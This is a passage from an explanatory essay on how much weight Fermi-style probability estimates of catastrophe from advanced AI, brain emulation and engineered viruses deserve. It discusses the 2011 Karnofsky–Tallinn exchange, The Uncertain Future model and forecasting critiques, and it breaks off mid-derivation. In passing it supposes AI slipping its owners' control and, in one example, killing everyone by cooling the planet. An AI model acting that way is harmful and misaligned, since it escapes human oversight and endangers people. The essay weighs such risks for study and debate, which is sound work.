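# How Much Weight to Give Fermi-Style Estimates of Risk from Advanced AI, Brain Emulation and Engineered Viruses

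## What a Fermi-style risk estimate is and how the argument over its weight began

A Fermi-style estimate is a rough figure reached by splitting an unknown quantity into factors, guessing each factor and combining the guesses. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was good at making such estimates and made his students practise them. Researchers and philanthropists have since used the method to estimate how likely a future technology is to cause a catastrophe. They have mostly considered AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, whole brain emulation (a software copy of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce what it does) and engineered viruses. The catastrophe is often existential, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. People who look at the same estimates disagree about whether to act on them, discount them or ignore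 them.

Fermi showed the method at its best when he asked his classes how many piano tuners there were in Chicago and gave them only the city's population. NASA's *Fermi's Piano Tuner Problem* sets out the steps. Chicago has about 3 million people. At four to a family, that makes 750,000 families, and if one in five owns a piano, there are 150,000 pianos. A tuner who services four pianos a day, five days a week, fifty weeks a year can handle 1,000 pianos, so there should be about 150 tuners. This assumes that each piano is tuned once a year, which the worked answer doesn't state. NASA expects the result to be off by a factor of 2 or 3 at most, and certainly by less than 10.

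Multiplying four or five guesses usually does no worse than that, because some guesses come out too high and others too low. If each guess is typically off by a factor of 2, in a random direction, the product is typically off by a factor of 2 raised to the square root of the number of guesses. Nine guesses then leave an answer off by about 2³ = 8, whereas nine errors in the same direction would leave it off by 2⁹ = 512. The method therefore depends on the errors being independent, but someone who is gloomy about a technology may well be gloomy at every step.

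### A toy model of a catastrophe

Now take a technology that nobody has built yet, and three guesses about it:

- There is a 50% chance that somebody builds it this century.
- If somebody does, there is a 20% chance that its owners lose control of it.
- If they lose control, there is a 10% chance that the damage spreads worldwide before anyone can stop it.

Multiplied together, these give 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, or a 1% chance of catastrophe this century. Each guess has to assume that the earlier steps have happened, or the product means very little. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 numerical claims about threats to humanity in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*. They describe this kind of chain as a standard way to handle an event with no precedent, by breaking it into events that do have precedents and multiplying their probabilities.

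The answer moves as fast as the guesses do.

| Somebody builds it | Owners lose control | Damage goes worldwide | Catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 20% | 50% | 5% |
| 50% | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 10% | 5% | 0.125% |
| 80% | 40% | 20% | 6.4% |

None of these rows is obviously unreasonable. Changing only the guess about worldwide spread from 1% to 50% multiplies the result by fifty. Being slightly more optimistic or pessimistic in all three guesses changes it by the same factor, as the last two rows show. A doubter could check an estimate of the number of piano tuners in a telephone directory, but there is no similar way to check this one.

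### The vocabulary of the dispute

The 1% is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim expressed as a probability, rather than an observed frequency. Credences can be tested in bulk by checking their calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 10% likely, about one in ten happens. This test requires many forecasts whose outcomes are already known. There are none for unprecedented catastrophes, so Beard and colleagues conclude that nobody can calibrate experts on them directly. They consider scoring experts on short-term AI milestones instead, but that only helps if skill at forecasting the next year carries over to forecasting the next century.

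A forecaster can take the inside view, which reasons from the particulars of the case, or the outside view, which reasons from how similar cases turned out. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* uses an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, in which a forecaster predicting how long a team will take to design a school curriculum can study the team and its plan or look up how long earlier teams took. Those earlier teams are a reference class, a set of past cases used to set a starting probability for a new one. The outside view tends to be more accurate on ordinary projects. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), hold that it is much more likely to produce a realistic forecast when both views are applied with equal skill, though they add that it may miss extreme outcomes that have no precedent.

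That exception covers most of the catastrophes at issue here. Some people have looked for a reference class anyway. Freitas Groff (2023) collected sets of events that, viewed in advance, might plausibly have included a takeover or extinction caused by superhuman AI. He derived starting probabilities from them, which he encourages readers to adjust by intuition. But somebody has to decide which past events count as similar, and that choice is itself a judgment about how AI will behave.

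Doubt about an estimate also comes in two kinds. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the values of a model's inputs, such as whether the chance of worldwide spread is 1% or 50%. Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the model has the right structure. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) use the example of an asteroid. Its position, velocity and mass are parameters, while leaving the other planets out of the calculation is a structural choice. They consider the two-way split too crude because it omits arithmetical mistakes and failures of the underlying theory. The missing step about yearly tunings in Fermi's problem is a small structural fault. The toy model may have a larger one, because two countries could fight a war over the technology while its owners remained in full control of it, and adjusting the three percentages would not account for that war.

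Analysts often handle parameter uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulation, in which they run the model many times with inputs drawn at random from their distributions and get a distribution of answers instead of one. Suppose the chance of worldwide spread is equally likely to be 1%, 10% or 50%, and the other two guesses stay the same. A third of the runs then give 0.1%, a third give 1% and a third give 5%. The average is about 2%, twice the original figure, because the 5% runs raise it more than the 0.1% runs lower it. Still, no run includes the war over the technology unless the modeller thinks to add it.

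All of this applies to any forecast, but three things make technological catastrophe harder to forecast than most events. First, as Seth Baum explains in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020), the most severe events have never happened, so nobody can calculate their probability from past event data.

A forecast for the century also goes uncorrected for decades, and people may react to the danger in the meantime. For their review, Beard and colleagues assume that people will keep reducing each risk about as much as they did when it was estimated, and they suspect that this assumption overstates the danger.

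The inputs can also differ by factors of thousands or millions, whereas Fermi's differed by factors of two. Beard and colleagues cite two estimates of the risk that laboratory work on influenza starts a pandemic. Both came from the same simple model, yet they differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. *Gain-of-Function Research* reports that the lower one amounted to one pandemic in 33 billion years. Researchers in that field have records of laboratory infections to draw on, while every source on AI in the 2020 review relied at least partly on subjective opinion.

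### Karnofsky, Tallinn and Amodei in 2011

Holden Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn had an early and unusually clear argument about these problems. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence, in 2007. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was donating to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a non-profit that aimed to make a future superhuman AI safe. When GiveWell (2011) interviewed the institute that February, the institute's representative said Tallinn had spent several days around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal of its ideas and had found none. GiveWell's interviewer replied that a conversation with Tallinn might push him toward changing his own mind.

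The conversation was by telephone on 10 May. Dario Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic a decade later, was also on the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published a paraphrase of the call, which both had edited, along with their emails up to 24 June.

Karnofsky complained that building safety tools so early was like designing Facebook before the Internet was in use. Tallinn replied that he was not treating the matter as an ordinary engineering problem. He put the probability of people dying from a disaster with AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do any intellectual task a person can) in "double digits", and compared himself to a patient with a terminal disease, who would rather try something than wait for the ideal moment. He did not give a chain of steps behind the figure, but he proposed that if Karnofsky's estimate differed, the two of them should sit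 down for a day or so, go over all the evidence behind both estimates, and see whether they could bring them closer together.

Amodei doubted that this would get at the problem. Tallinn had said that the work felt like defusing a bomb, which Amodei thought assumed far too much understanding of the situation. In his view, there might be no bomb, or it might look nothing like what they expected, and their attempts to defuse it might be the actions most likely to set it off. He thought the most likely possibility was that the institute's basic concepts, "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI, would not apply at all to what actually happened. His objection was almost entirely about model uncertainty. He did not offer a lower number than Tallinn's, and a day spent comparing numbers would not have answered him. Karnofsky took a middle position. He would grant that there was a bomb, but nobody on the call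 knew anything about bombs, and he thought that at some level of ignorance it makes sense to work on something else. Tallinn thought the burden of proof lay with the doubters, given what human intelligence had already done to the planet.

In the emails, Karnofsky said he expected the first AGI to work like Google Maps, as a tool that calculates a plan and reports it to a person without carrying it out. If so, he argued, most of the institute's research would be irrelevant. Tallinn kept asking for probabilities. When Karnofsky described AGI as very far off, Tallinn asked him to quantify that, and gave his own estimate of at least a 10% chance that it would arrive within two decades, by 2031. Karnofsky found the figure reasonable. By "far" he had meant technologically far, with many powerful specialised AIs coming first, any of which might make the institute's work obsolete. The two could therefore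 agree on the probability of AGI and still disagree about what to do in 2011. Karnofsky also wrote that putting a number on something he had "very little sense of" sometimes made his message less clear.

On 24 June Tallinn summarized Karnofsky's position as he understood it. Karnofsky was at least 99% sure that the first AGI would be a tool like Google Maps, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to create a more dangerous sort of AGI. Tallinn gave this combination less than 10% on the "too many ANDs" heuristic alone, and probably less than 1% after weighing the other evidence. For three conditions to have a 99% chance of all holding, each needs a probability of about 99.7%, given the ones before it. If each has a probability of 46%, their joint probability is about 10%.

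Karnofsky answered that this was not exactly his view. He thought it most likely that specialised AI would overtake the institute's work before any AGI existed, and he saw a strong possibility that everyone had "the whole framework wrong". He suggested that their remaining differences were less about computer science than about philosophy: how to quantify uncertainty, deal with conjunctions and act on low probabilities. He added that they also had different intuitions about how people would use an AI. Tallinn replied, with a smiley, that there was "really one mathematically correct way of dealing with uncertainty and conjunctions" and that he hoped he was on the right side of it. Karnofsky doubted that they disagreed about the mathematics. He wrote that their probabilities were not well defined to begin with, and that anyone can rephrase a prediction to sound like a long string of conjunctions.

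The toy model illustrates his point. If somebody has built the technology, the guesses above put the chance of catastrophe at 20% × 10% = 2%. A more worried person might instead list what has to go right for the world to stay safe: the builders take care, nobody steals the design, rivals hold back, inspectors catch faults in time, and the emergency shutdown works. If each of these has a generous 90% chance, given that the ones before it hold, the chance of safety is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which leaves 41% for catastrophe. Each list looks sensible on its own, but Tallinn was right that mathematics rules out accepting both. It doesn't determine which guesses to give up, and Karnofsky had the stronger argument on that question.

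A commenter under *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disagreed with his diagnosis and thought that both men had left too many assumptions unstated. Karnofsky later came to take the danger seriously, though he did not credit a better estimate for the change. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he recalled having assumed that the relevant experts must have strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to voice. When Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, he expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, but they did neither, and the criticisms he saw did not persuade him. By early 2015 he regarded the problem of giving AI the right goals as a real risk.

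People hold three main positions on how much weight to give these estimates. Some would build explicit models and use the resulting numbers. The website The Uncertain Future let visitors do this with their own guesses, and *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* recommends it for a subject with this much uncertainty and such high stakes. Others would disregard the numbers because they think the long-run course of a new technology is virtually impossible to predict. Still others would give the numbers partial weight, moving each estimate back towards what they would have expected without the model, and moving it further the less reliable the model is. Karnofsky set out roughly this method later in 2011.

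## The case for building explicit models and using their numbers

The people who built the website The Uncertain Future believed that everyone already acts on some probability of advanced AI, and that it is better to write that probability down and see what follows. The site turned a visitor's guesses on thirteen questions into a year-by-year probability that human-level AI would exist. A note published with the program's code, the Singularity Institute's *Uncertain Future*, credits Steve Rayhawk, Anna Salamon and five colleagues, who did most of the work in the summer of 2008. The institute announced the release on 12 December 2009. It later let anyone download the code, according to *The Uncertain Future Forecasting Project Goes Open-Source* (2011).

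The program estimated only whether and when somebody builds the technology, which is the first guess in the toy model, and the chance that some other disaster comes first. It did not estimate the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, but its builders' arguments for using numbers apply to the later guesses too.

### How the program turned guesses into a curve

The Uncertain Future's home page, *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, divides the problem into four questions: whether human-level AI is possible in principle, how long it will take if business goes on as usual, what happens if a nuclear war or another catastrophe interrupts the research, and what happens if ways of boosting human intelligence speed it up. Human-level AI here means a system that solves problems and pursues goals in the real world as competently as a person, whether or not it is conscious.

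The possibility question takes a single percentage. For the time under business as usual, the builders distinguished two routes to AI. One is "neuromorphic" AI, a software model that copies the human brain closely enough to reproduce its general intelligence. This is close to whole brain emulation, except that it need not copy any particular person. *A5 Math*, one of the site's technical pages, gives the rule for any year, such as 2030:

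P(neuromorphic AI in 2030) = P(AI is possible) × P(enough hardware in 2030) × P(enough knowledge of the brain in 2030)

A visitor who put these at 80%, 50% and 30% would get 12%. The hardware term is itself a small Fermi estimate. The visitor guesses how much computing power a brain model needs, how much the best-funded project can spend on computers, and when Moore's law, the exponential improvement in computer chips, will level off. The program then calculates the chance that the project can afford enough computing power. For the other route, AI that does not copy the brain, the visitor draws a curve over the years.

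The intelligence boost comes mainly from iterated embryo selection, which nobody has yet developed. Scientists would breed several generations of embryos in the laboratory, each time picking those with genes linked to research ability. *A9 Math* measures the work of the resulting researchers in "science years". The model starts with 100,000 ordinary researchers. If 10,000 selected ones have grown up and each does the work of ten, research goes twice as fast. If other enhancements make everybody 1.5 times as productive, the world does three years of research in one, and AI arrives sooner. The model counts nobody as a researcher before age 20, so embryos conceived in 2040 make no difference until 2060.

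Finally, the visitor gives a yearly chance of a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, bad enough to set AI research back by decades. A run of the model ends when AI arrives, such a catastrophe happens or the year 2070 is reached, whichever comes first. *A10 Math* adds the probabilities of AI and catastrophe and subtracts their product to avoid double-counting the cases in which both happen. With a 50% chance of AI by 2050 and a 20% chance of catastrophe, there is a 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 60% chance that at least one has happened by then.

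Most of the inputs are lognormal distributions, meaning that the quantity's logarithm follows the ordinary bell curve. The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives two reasons for this choice. First, a lognormal can express uncertainty that spans orders of magnitude, such as that of a visitor who may be unsure of a brain's computing power by a factor of a thousand either way. Second, multiplying many independent quantities produces a lognormal, just as adding them produces a bell curve, so a lognormal suits a quantity that depends on several factors.

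For dates, the site's builders counted years from 1950, roughly when serious work on AI began. They took one of their suggested curves for AI that does not copy the brain from a 1998 paper by Nick Bostrom. The base-10 logarithm of the number of years has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so the curve centres on 100 years after 1950, or 2050, with about two-thirds of the probability between 2013 and 2108. It also puts about 13% of the probability before 2010, although no such AI existed by then. The builders said they chose the shape because it was convenient and roughly right.

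*Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) describes its whole model as a continuous-time Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, in which the probability of each variable depends directly only on the variables with arrows into it. In the continuous-time version, a variable can change at any moment, at a rate that depends on the current state of its causes. *Uncertain and negative evidence in continuous time Bayesian networks* (Sturlaugson and Sheppard, 2015) calls such a system "factored", meaning that many small pieces replace one table of every possible state of the world. A modeller can then improve one piece, such as hardware, without redoing the rest. But Rayhawk and colleagues fixed the arrows in advance, so visitors could change any number but could not add a cause.

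### Acting as if one had a probability

People can refuse to state probabilities, the model builders write, but "refusing to have probabilities is much harder". Their example is a pedestrian who looks left and right for cars before crossing the road but does not look up for falling anvils. The pedestrian treats cars as likelier without having any anvil statistics. In the same way, many people feel that it makes no sense to give AI a probability without data or a proven theory, but how much they worry about AI, or spend on it, still depends on how plausible AI seems to them.

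The pedestrian's behaviour implies only an upper limit on the probability they assign to an injury. If looking up takes a cent's worth of time and would always prevent a $10 million injury, not looking up makes sense at any probability below one in a billion. Ignoring AI likewise implies only an upper limit on a funder's estimate of the risk. That may be enough to criticise the funder, but it is much less precise than the 12% in the example above.

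The model builders have a similar answer for people who say there is no scientific knowledge about such technologies. They argue that human colonies on Mars are more likely than human colonies on Neptune, which are more likely than badger colonies on Neptune, so people must have some information to go on. This is a good reply to anyone who would give every unknown event a 50% chance. But a person can be sure of this order without having any idea whether a human colony on Mars is ten or ten thousand times as likely as one on Neptune.

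The builders get from rankings to numbers by treating probabilities as betting odds. They cite "Dutch book" theorems, which show that a person whose odds break the rules of probability can accept bets that together lose money whatever happens. If a woman puts 30% on human-level AI arriving by 2050 and 80% on its not arriving by then, she should be willing to pay 30 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it arrives and 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. If she buys both, she pays $1.10 and gets back $1 either way.

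She can prevent the loss by making her two numbers add up to 100%, but 1% and 99% prevent it as well as 99% and 1%. The theorems are a reason to let a program combine the guesses, because few people can keep thirteen of them consistent in their heads, but they give no reason to think that the answer is accurate. They also assume that she would buy and sell a ticket at the same price. If she would pay no more than 10 cents for the first ticket and sell it for no less than 60, nobody can force that loss on her, but she has no single probability for the program to use. Tallinn's "one mathematically correct way of dealing with uncertainty" holds only within roughly these limits.

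If a visitor enters 5% and the right answer turns out to be one in a million, the builders say, "You'll probably be OK". Someone who says 5% already expects, 19 times out of 20, to learn that the event won't happen, so a later fall towards zero is no great surprise. Entering one in a million when the right answer is 5% is a much more alarming mistake. The average of a person's possible future estimates has to equal the present one, so if one in a million is an honest estimate, the chance that new evidence will raise it to 5% is at most 0.000001 ÷ 0.05, or one in 50,000.

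They are right about surprise, but an unsurprising mistake can still be expensive. A funder who uses 5% when the correct figure was one in a million overstates the value of preventing the catastrophe by a factor of 50,000, and may take money from something that works. The defence also gets weaker each time it is used. Somebody who gives 5% to each of a hundred strange dangers is predicting that about five of them will happen. If none does, 5% was too high to count as harmless caution.

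### Splitting the question

The program asks a visitor for thirteen guesses instead of just the year because, its builders say, two ways of reaching an answer are better than one. If the program's curve differs wildly from the visitor's own impression, at least one of them is wrong. The builders do not claim that the program's answer is the right one. The visitor may have combined the pieces badly, in which case the program helps, but the visitor's impression may also draw on something that none of the pieces included.

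Rayhawk and colleagues make a stronger case for splitting a question into parts as a way to handle disagreement. They imagine two users, Bob and Jane, who disagree about AI. If each can only repeat an overall impression, they make no progress, but if they compare inputs, they may find that they differ only about, say, how long Moore's law will last, and can then study that. This locates a disagreement only if both people accept the same list of parts. In their argument about AI, Karnofsky and Tallinn found that they hardly differed about dates, but The Uncertain Future had no input for what still divided them, such as whether the first AGI would be a tool.

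Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, uses the method more modestly, to find what range of views is reasonable. He had met intelligent people who were certain that the Singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, was nonsense, and others equally certain that it should be one of humanity's central concerns. He writes its probability as a product of three conditional probabilities, beginning with human-level AI within 100 years. If each factor can reasonably lie anywhere from 10% to 90%, the product lies between 0.1% and 73%, which rules out certainty on either side but allows nearly every view in between.

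Rayhawk and colleagues also complain that the best-known futurists each describe only one scenario. Citing work by Kahneman and his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky, they warn that even experts put too much confidence in specific scenarios that are easy to picture. When people enter full probability distributions instead, many discover that they give their own "mainline" scenario less than half of the total probability. If five independent developments each have an 80% chance of going as expected, all five do so only 33% of the time. Each would need a chance of about 87% for the whole scenario to be as likely as not. This seems to me the builders' best argument, since it needs only very rough inputs.

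### Thirteen made-up numbers

The usual objection is that multiplying guesses in a program does not turn them into knowledge, and that an answer like 12% looks far more precise than it is. The site shows how bad the problem can be. It listed published opinions beside the questions, and visitors could load many of them as inputs with one click. The budgets below come from the help page *How much money will be available for the most well-funded neuromorphic AI*, and the other entries are the central values of the site's suggested inputs.

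| Input | Lowest or earliest | Highest or latest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that human-level AI is possible | 1% (Roger Penrose) | 90% (Stephen Hawking) |
| Operations per second to simulate a brain | 3 × 10¹⁴ (Ray Kurzweil) | 2 × 10¹⁹ (Blue Brain project) |
| Computer budget of the leading brain project | $1 million | $500 million |
| Year of sufficient knowledge of the brain | 2018 (Henry Markram) | 2266 (Steven Rose) |
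| Yearly chance of a non-nuclear catastrophe | 0.002% | 2% |

Asking specialists does not necessarily narrow the range. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal presents a survey in which AI experts estimated the chance of human extinction within five years. Their answers ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

The builders warn that most people are overconfident, and advise visitors to widen their distributions. Because guesses tend to drift towards the last number the guesser saw, an effect called anchoring, they also warn that anyone who starts from the site's defaults will probably adjust them too little. Retaking the questionnaire on another day and averaging the answers can help. They also tell visitors not to shade an estimate to be on the safe side, because caution should come in only when they decide what to do.

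This is good advice, and a wide curve is less open to the objection of false precision than a single percentage. But the site's builders chose the anchors themselves, and they didn't always widen the distributions. In 2008 the geneticist George Church predicted that sequencing a human genome would cost $1,000 by 2009. The site turned this into a curve centred on 2010 with a standard deviation of about one year. That curve implied a chance of less than 1 in 4,000 that it would take until 2014 or later, but sequencing didn't fall to that price until the mid-2010s at the earliest.

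The site also misread some of the people whose views it used as suggested inputs. The 5% it assigned to the philosopher John Searle rests on his argument that running a program is not enough for thinking. That argument leaves open whether a program could do everything a thinker does, which is all that the site's definition of human-level AI requires. The site also credited the astronomer Martin Rees with 50% odds of human extinction this century, but in his 2003 book he gave those odds for the survival of present civilisation. If Bob deferred to the experts on subjects he didn't know, as Rayhawk and colleagues suggested he could, he would be relying on the site's reading of their views.

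### How the inputs have aged

The site offered three estimates of when Moore's law would end: between 2015 and 2025, based on remarks by Gordon Moore; no earlier than 2029, based on a prediction by Intel's Pat Gelsinger; and Kurzweil's estimate of a century or more. Eighteen years later, the industry still disagrees about whether it has ended. APNIC Labs describes exponential growth from tens of transistors on a chip in the early 1960s to some 100 billion in the mid-2020s. SemiAnalysis' *A Century of Moore's Law*, a sponsored post, quotes Gelsinger, by then Intel's chief executive, predicting another decade at the same pace or faster. It also quotes Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia saying that Moore's law "isn't possible anymore".

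People discussing Moore's law may not be talking about the same thing. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* quotes Moore as saying that the name had come to cover almost anything in the semiconductor industry that makes a straight line on a logarithmic plot. The Uncertain Future used it to mean transistors per chip in its list of questions and answers, and computing power per dollar beside the input. Only the second affected the calculation. The two can grow at different rates. The speed of a single processor core rose by 52% a year between 1986 and 2003 but by only 7% a year between 2011 and 2018, while transistor counts kept climbing. A visitor who was right about transistors could therefore still have entered the wrong date.

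Hardware may not have been the main obstacle to copying a brain. By Kurzweil's estimate, the fastest supercomputers of 2008 were already powerful enough. Markram's date of 2018 passed without a working copy of a human brain, although the Blue Brain Project and the European Human Brain Project had attracted more than a billion euros. Embryo selection is also behind schedule. The model's builders cited experts who expected scientists to derive human sperm and eggs from stem cells between 2013 and 2018, but *Iterated embryo selection* still lists this as the main technical obstacle. In the model, researchers selected as embryos must grow up first, so they cannot speed anything up before the second half of the 2040s.

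The disaster inputs are much harder to check. Stanford professor Martin Hellman suggested a 1% annual chance of nuclear war between major powers, which compounds to 45% over the model's sixty years. No such war has happened since 2010, but at 1% a year there was an 85% chance of avoiding one for those sixteen years. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Nuclear weapons*, puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next century at 20–50%, or roughly 0.2–0.7% a year. The program needed the chance of a war terrible enough to halt AI research for decades, which isn't quite what either figure estimates.

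The program's structure has a bigger fault. The builders put most of their detail into copying the brain, but AI has advanced mainly through neural networks that companies train with vast amounts of data and computing power. The program includes these networks in its other route, for which the visitor drew a single curve, with no separate inputs for money, hardware or data. The builders also let enhanced humans speed up AI research, but didn't let AI programs do so before reaching human level. Widening the thirteen distributions would not have revealed these omissions to a visitor. The builders did acknowledge other simplifications, including treating the inputs as independent, and wanted to add more parameters later.

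### Defenders of explicit models today

Others have continued to build such models. The best known is Joseph Carlsmith's chain of steps towards an AI catastrophe. *Existential Risk Modelling with Continuous-Time Markov Chains*, a post on the EA Forum, applies related mathematics to the risk estimates in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. The post calls the method "mathematically accurate", which is fair, but the results can be no better than Ord's judgments. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* concedes that AGI is far harder to forecast than a novel government programme or a new kind of business. It notes that these also lack precedents, and treats the difficulty as a reason to model more carefully.

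Another defence of explicit models is that the alternatives are worse. Rayhawk and colleagues argued in 2009 that trend lines break when circumstances change and that one expert's scenarios cover too few of the possibilities. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* says that the mathematics of ordinary cost-benefit analysis "breaks down" when the outcomes include an existential catastrophe of deeply uncertain probability. This is also a problem for explicit models, because a model with deeply uncertain inputs produces the kind of probability that cost-benefit analysis cannot handle.

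For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, collects numerical forecasts about AI without building an explicit model. It surveys computer scientists, economists and other experts every month and compares their views with the public's. Its motive is close to that of Rayhawk and colleagues, since there are many conflicting stories about AI but little systematic record of what people expect. The panellists answer each question directly, so Bob and Jane could not trace their disagreement to a particular input. But some of the questions concern the next few years, so the institute can check those answers while the panel is still running.

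## The case that distant technology is too unpredictable for the models to count

Many people would give a model like The Uncertain Future no weight, however carefully a visitor answered its thirteen questions, because they think the long-run course of a new technology is "virtually impossible to predict". This common claim, the unpredictability principle, has no particular author. In *Karnofsky on forecasting and what science does*, Karnofsky gives a version of it from an imagined critic: "It is not possible to predict the future 20 years out." He calls this a decent argument, but he thinks people somewhat overestimate how futile prediction is, and he had a contractor scoring old forecasts to find out.

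Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, attribute the principle to "strong" sceptics about AI, who think that nobody can make meaningful long-term predictions about technology, or that shorter-term predictions should come first. Their examples include the philosopher Margaret Boden and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who looked no more than ten years ahead when he analysed AI's economic effects. Fisher and Severini distinguish them from "weak" sceptics such as Theodore Modis, who makes long-range forecasts but expects growth to level off in an S-shaped curve. Modis offers a rival model, which needs as much evidence as the one he opposes. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72%, but in the United States it has since passed 90%.

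### Four claims in one phrase

People who call a technology unpredictable may mean any of four things:

- Nobody can foresee when it will arrive or what its design will be.
- Nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe from it except by guessing.
- Nobody can foresee whether acting now will help.
- The catastrophe is unlikely.

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument for the claim about dates and designs. He argued that the growth of knowledge shapes history, and that nobody can predict what scientists will discover, because predicting a discovery in full would amount to making it. In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, Masrani writes that Popper "proved" in 1957 that nobody can predict the future of humanity, and uses this against longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority.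 But Popper accepted that people could predict what would happen under stated conditions, and most guesses in a Fermi-style estimate are predictions of this kind. The toy model's second guess, for example, is about what happens if somebody builds the technology.

It is harder to estimate how likely people are to lose control of a machine when nobody knows what kind of machine it will be. Still, a life insurer can set a sensible premium without knowing when or how any particular customer will die, because it has records of millions of deaths. The dispute about AI is over whether anything can take the place of such records.

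Not knowing the design is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to act now, because safety work on the wrong kind of machine may be useless. Karnofsky made this complaint to Tallinn in 2011, but it has little to do with the probability of a catastrophe. A funder who knew that the probability was exactly 10% might still have no idea whether a grant would reduce it. A government could be fairly sure that a stockpile of masks would help in a pandemic, even if it had no idea how likely one was.

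None of this makes the catastrophe unlikely. The other three claims are about what people know, and knowing less about a danger doesn't make people safer from it.

### No reference class, no theory, no track record

The best argument for disregarding the numbers comes from *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They object to governments relying on forecasts of extinction, though they don't object in principle to giving a unique event a probability and think the forecasts may be useful to companies and other private decision makers. They argue that a forecaster can convince a doubter only by pointing to past cases, reasoning from a theory or asking for trust in the forecaster's own judgment, and that all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

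A car insurer sets its prices from past accidents among similar drivers. It has to decide which drivers count as similar, but Narayanan and Kapoor suppose that the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so, which an insurer can tolerate. The psychologist Philip Tetlock defends the same method for more unusual events. No country had left the euro when Greece seemed about to in 2015, but a forecaster could look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these helps a forecaster with the main questions, which are whether people will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

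They are right about losing control, for which I can't think of a good precedent either. But they also say that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. If so, we should give an estimate gradually less weight as the comparisons get worse, and they don't show at what point we should give it none. The Industrial Revolution is at least some guide to whether a technology can transform most people's lives within a century or two.

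Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a good theory comes from asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and because the frequency of impacts depends on their energy in a regular way, they can extrapolate to large ones that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help to show how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. With AI, the unknowns are technological progress and how people govern it, and there are no comparable laws for either. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain, as The Uncertain Future did for one of its routes. Narayanan and Kapoor call such assumptions far more tenuous than those used for asteroids, and add that they have no bearing on loss of control. *Dark Speculation* (2025) also argues that nobody can list all the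 harms that the most advanced AI might do.

That leaves personal judgment. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and forecasters with good records spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the forecasters' was 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave answers too close to zero to see on the tournament's graph. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found the kind of speculation anybody might engage in, such as that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

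The answers are so far apart that many of these people must be wrong by a large factor. The disagreement alone doesn't show whether their answers are too high or too low.

### Could anyone tell if the estimates were too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions is no reason to trust an unexplained estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. They give the example of a forecaster who is excellent at calling elections and announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe this, because skill at predicting elections is no evidence of skill at predicting alien landings.

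Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a habit of overestimating rare dangers is "simply empirically undetectable" in a forecaster's record. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one in a million chance. If the two forecast different sets of events and are graded by the Brier score, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance that the truthful one scores better. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts.

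The numbers are this large mainly because the two forecast different events, so that one of them may get harder questions by luck. Tournaments can give everyone the same questions, which removes most of that luck. If the cautious forecaster's minimum is ε, the two Brier scores then differ by ε³/3 per question on average, with a variance of about ε⁴/3. For a 95% chance of the right result, the number of questions needed is about

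2.7 × (ε⁴/3) ÷ (ε³/3)² = 8.1/ε²

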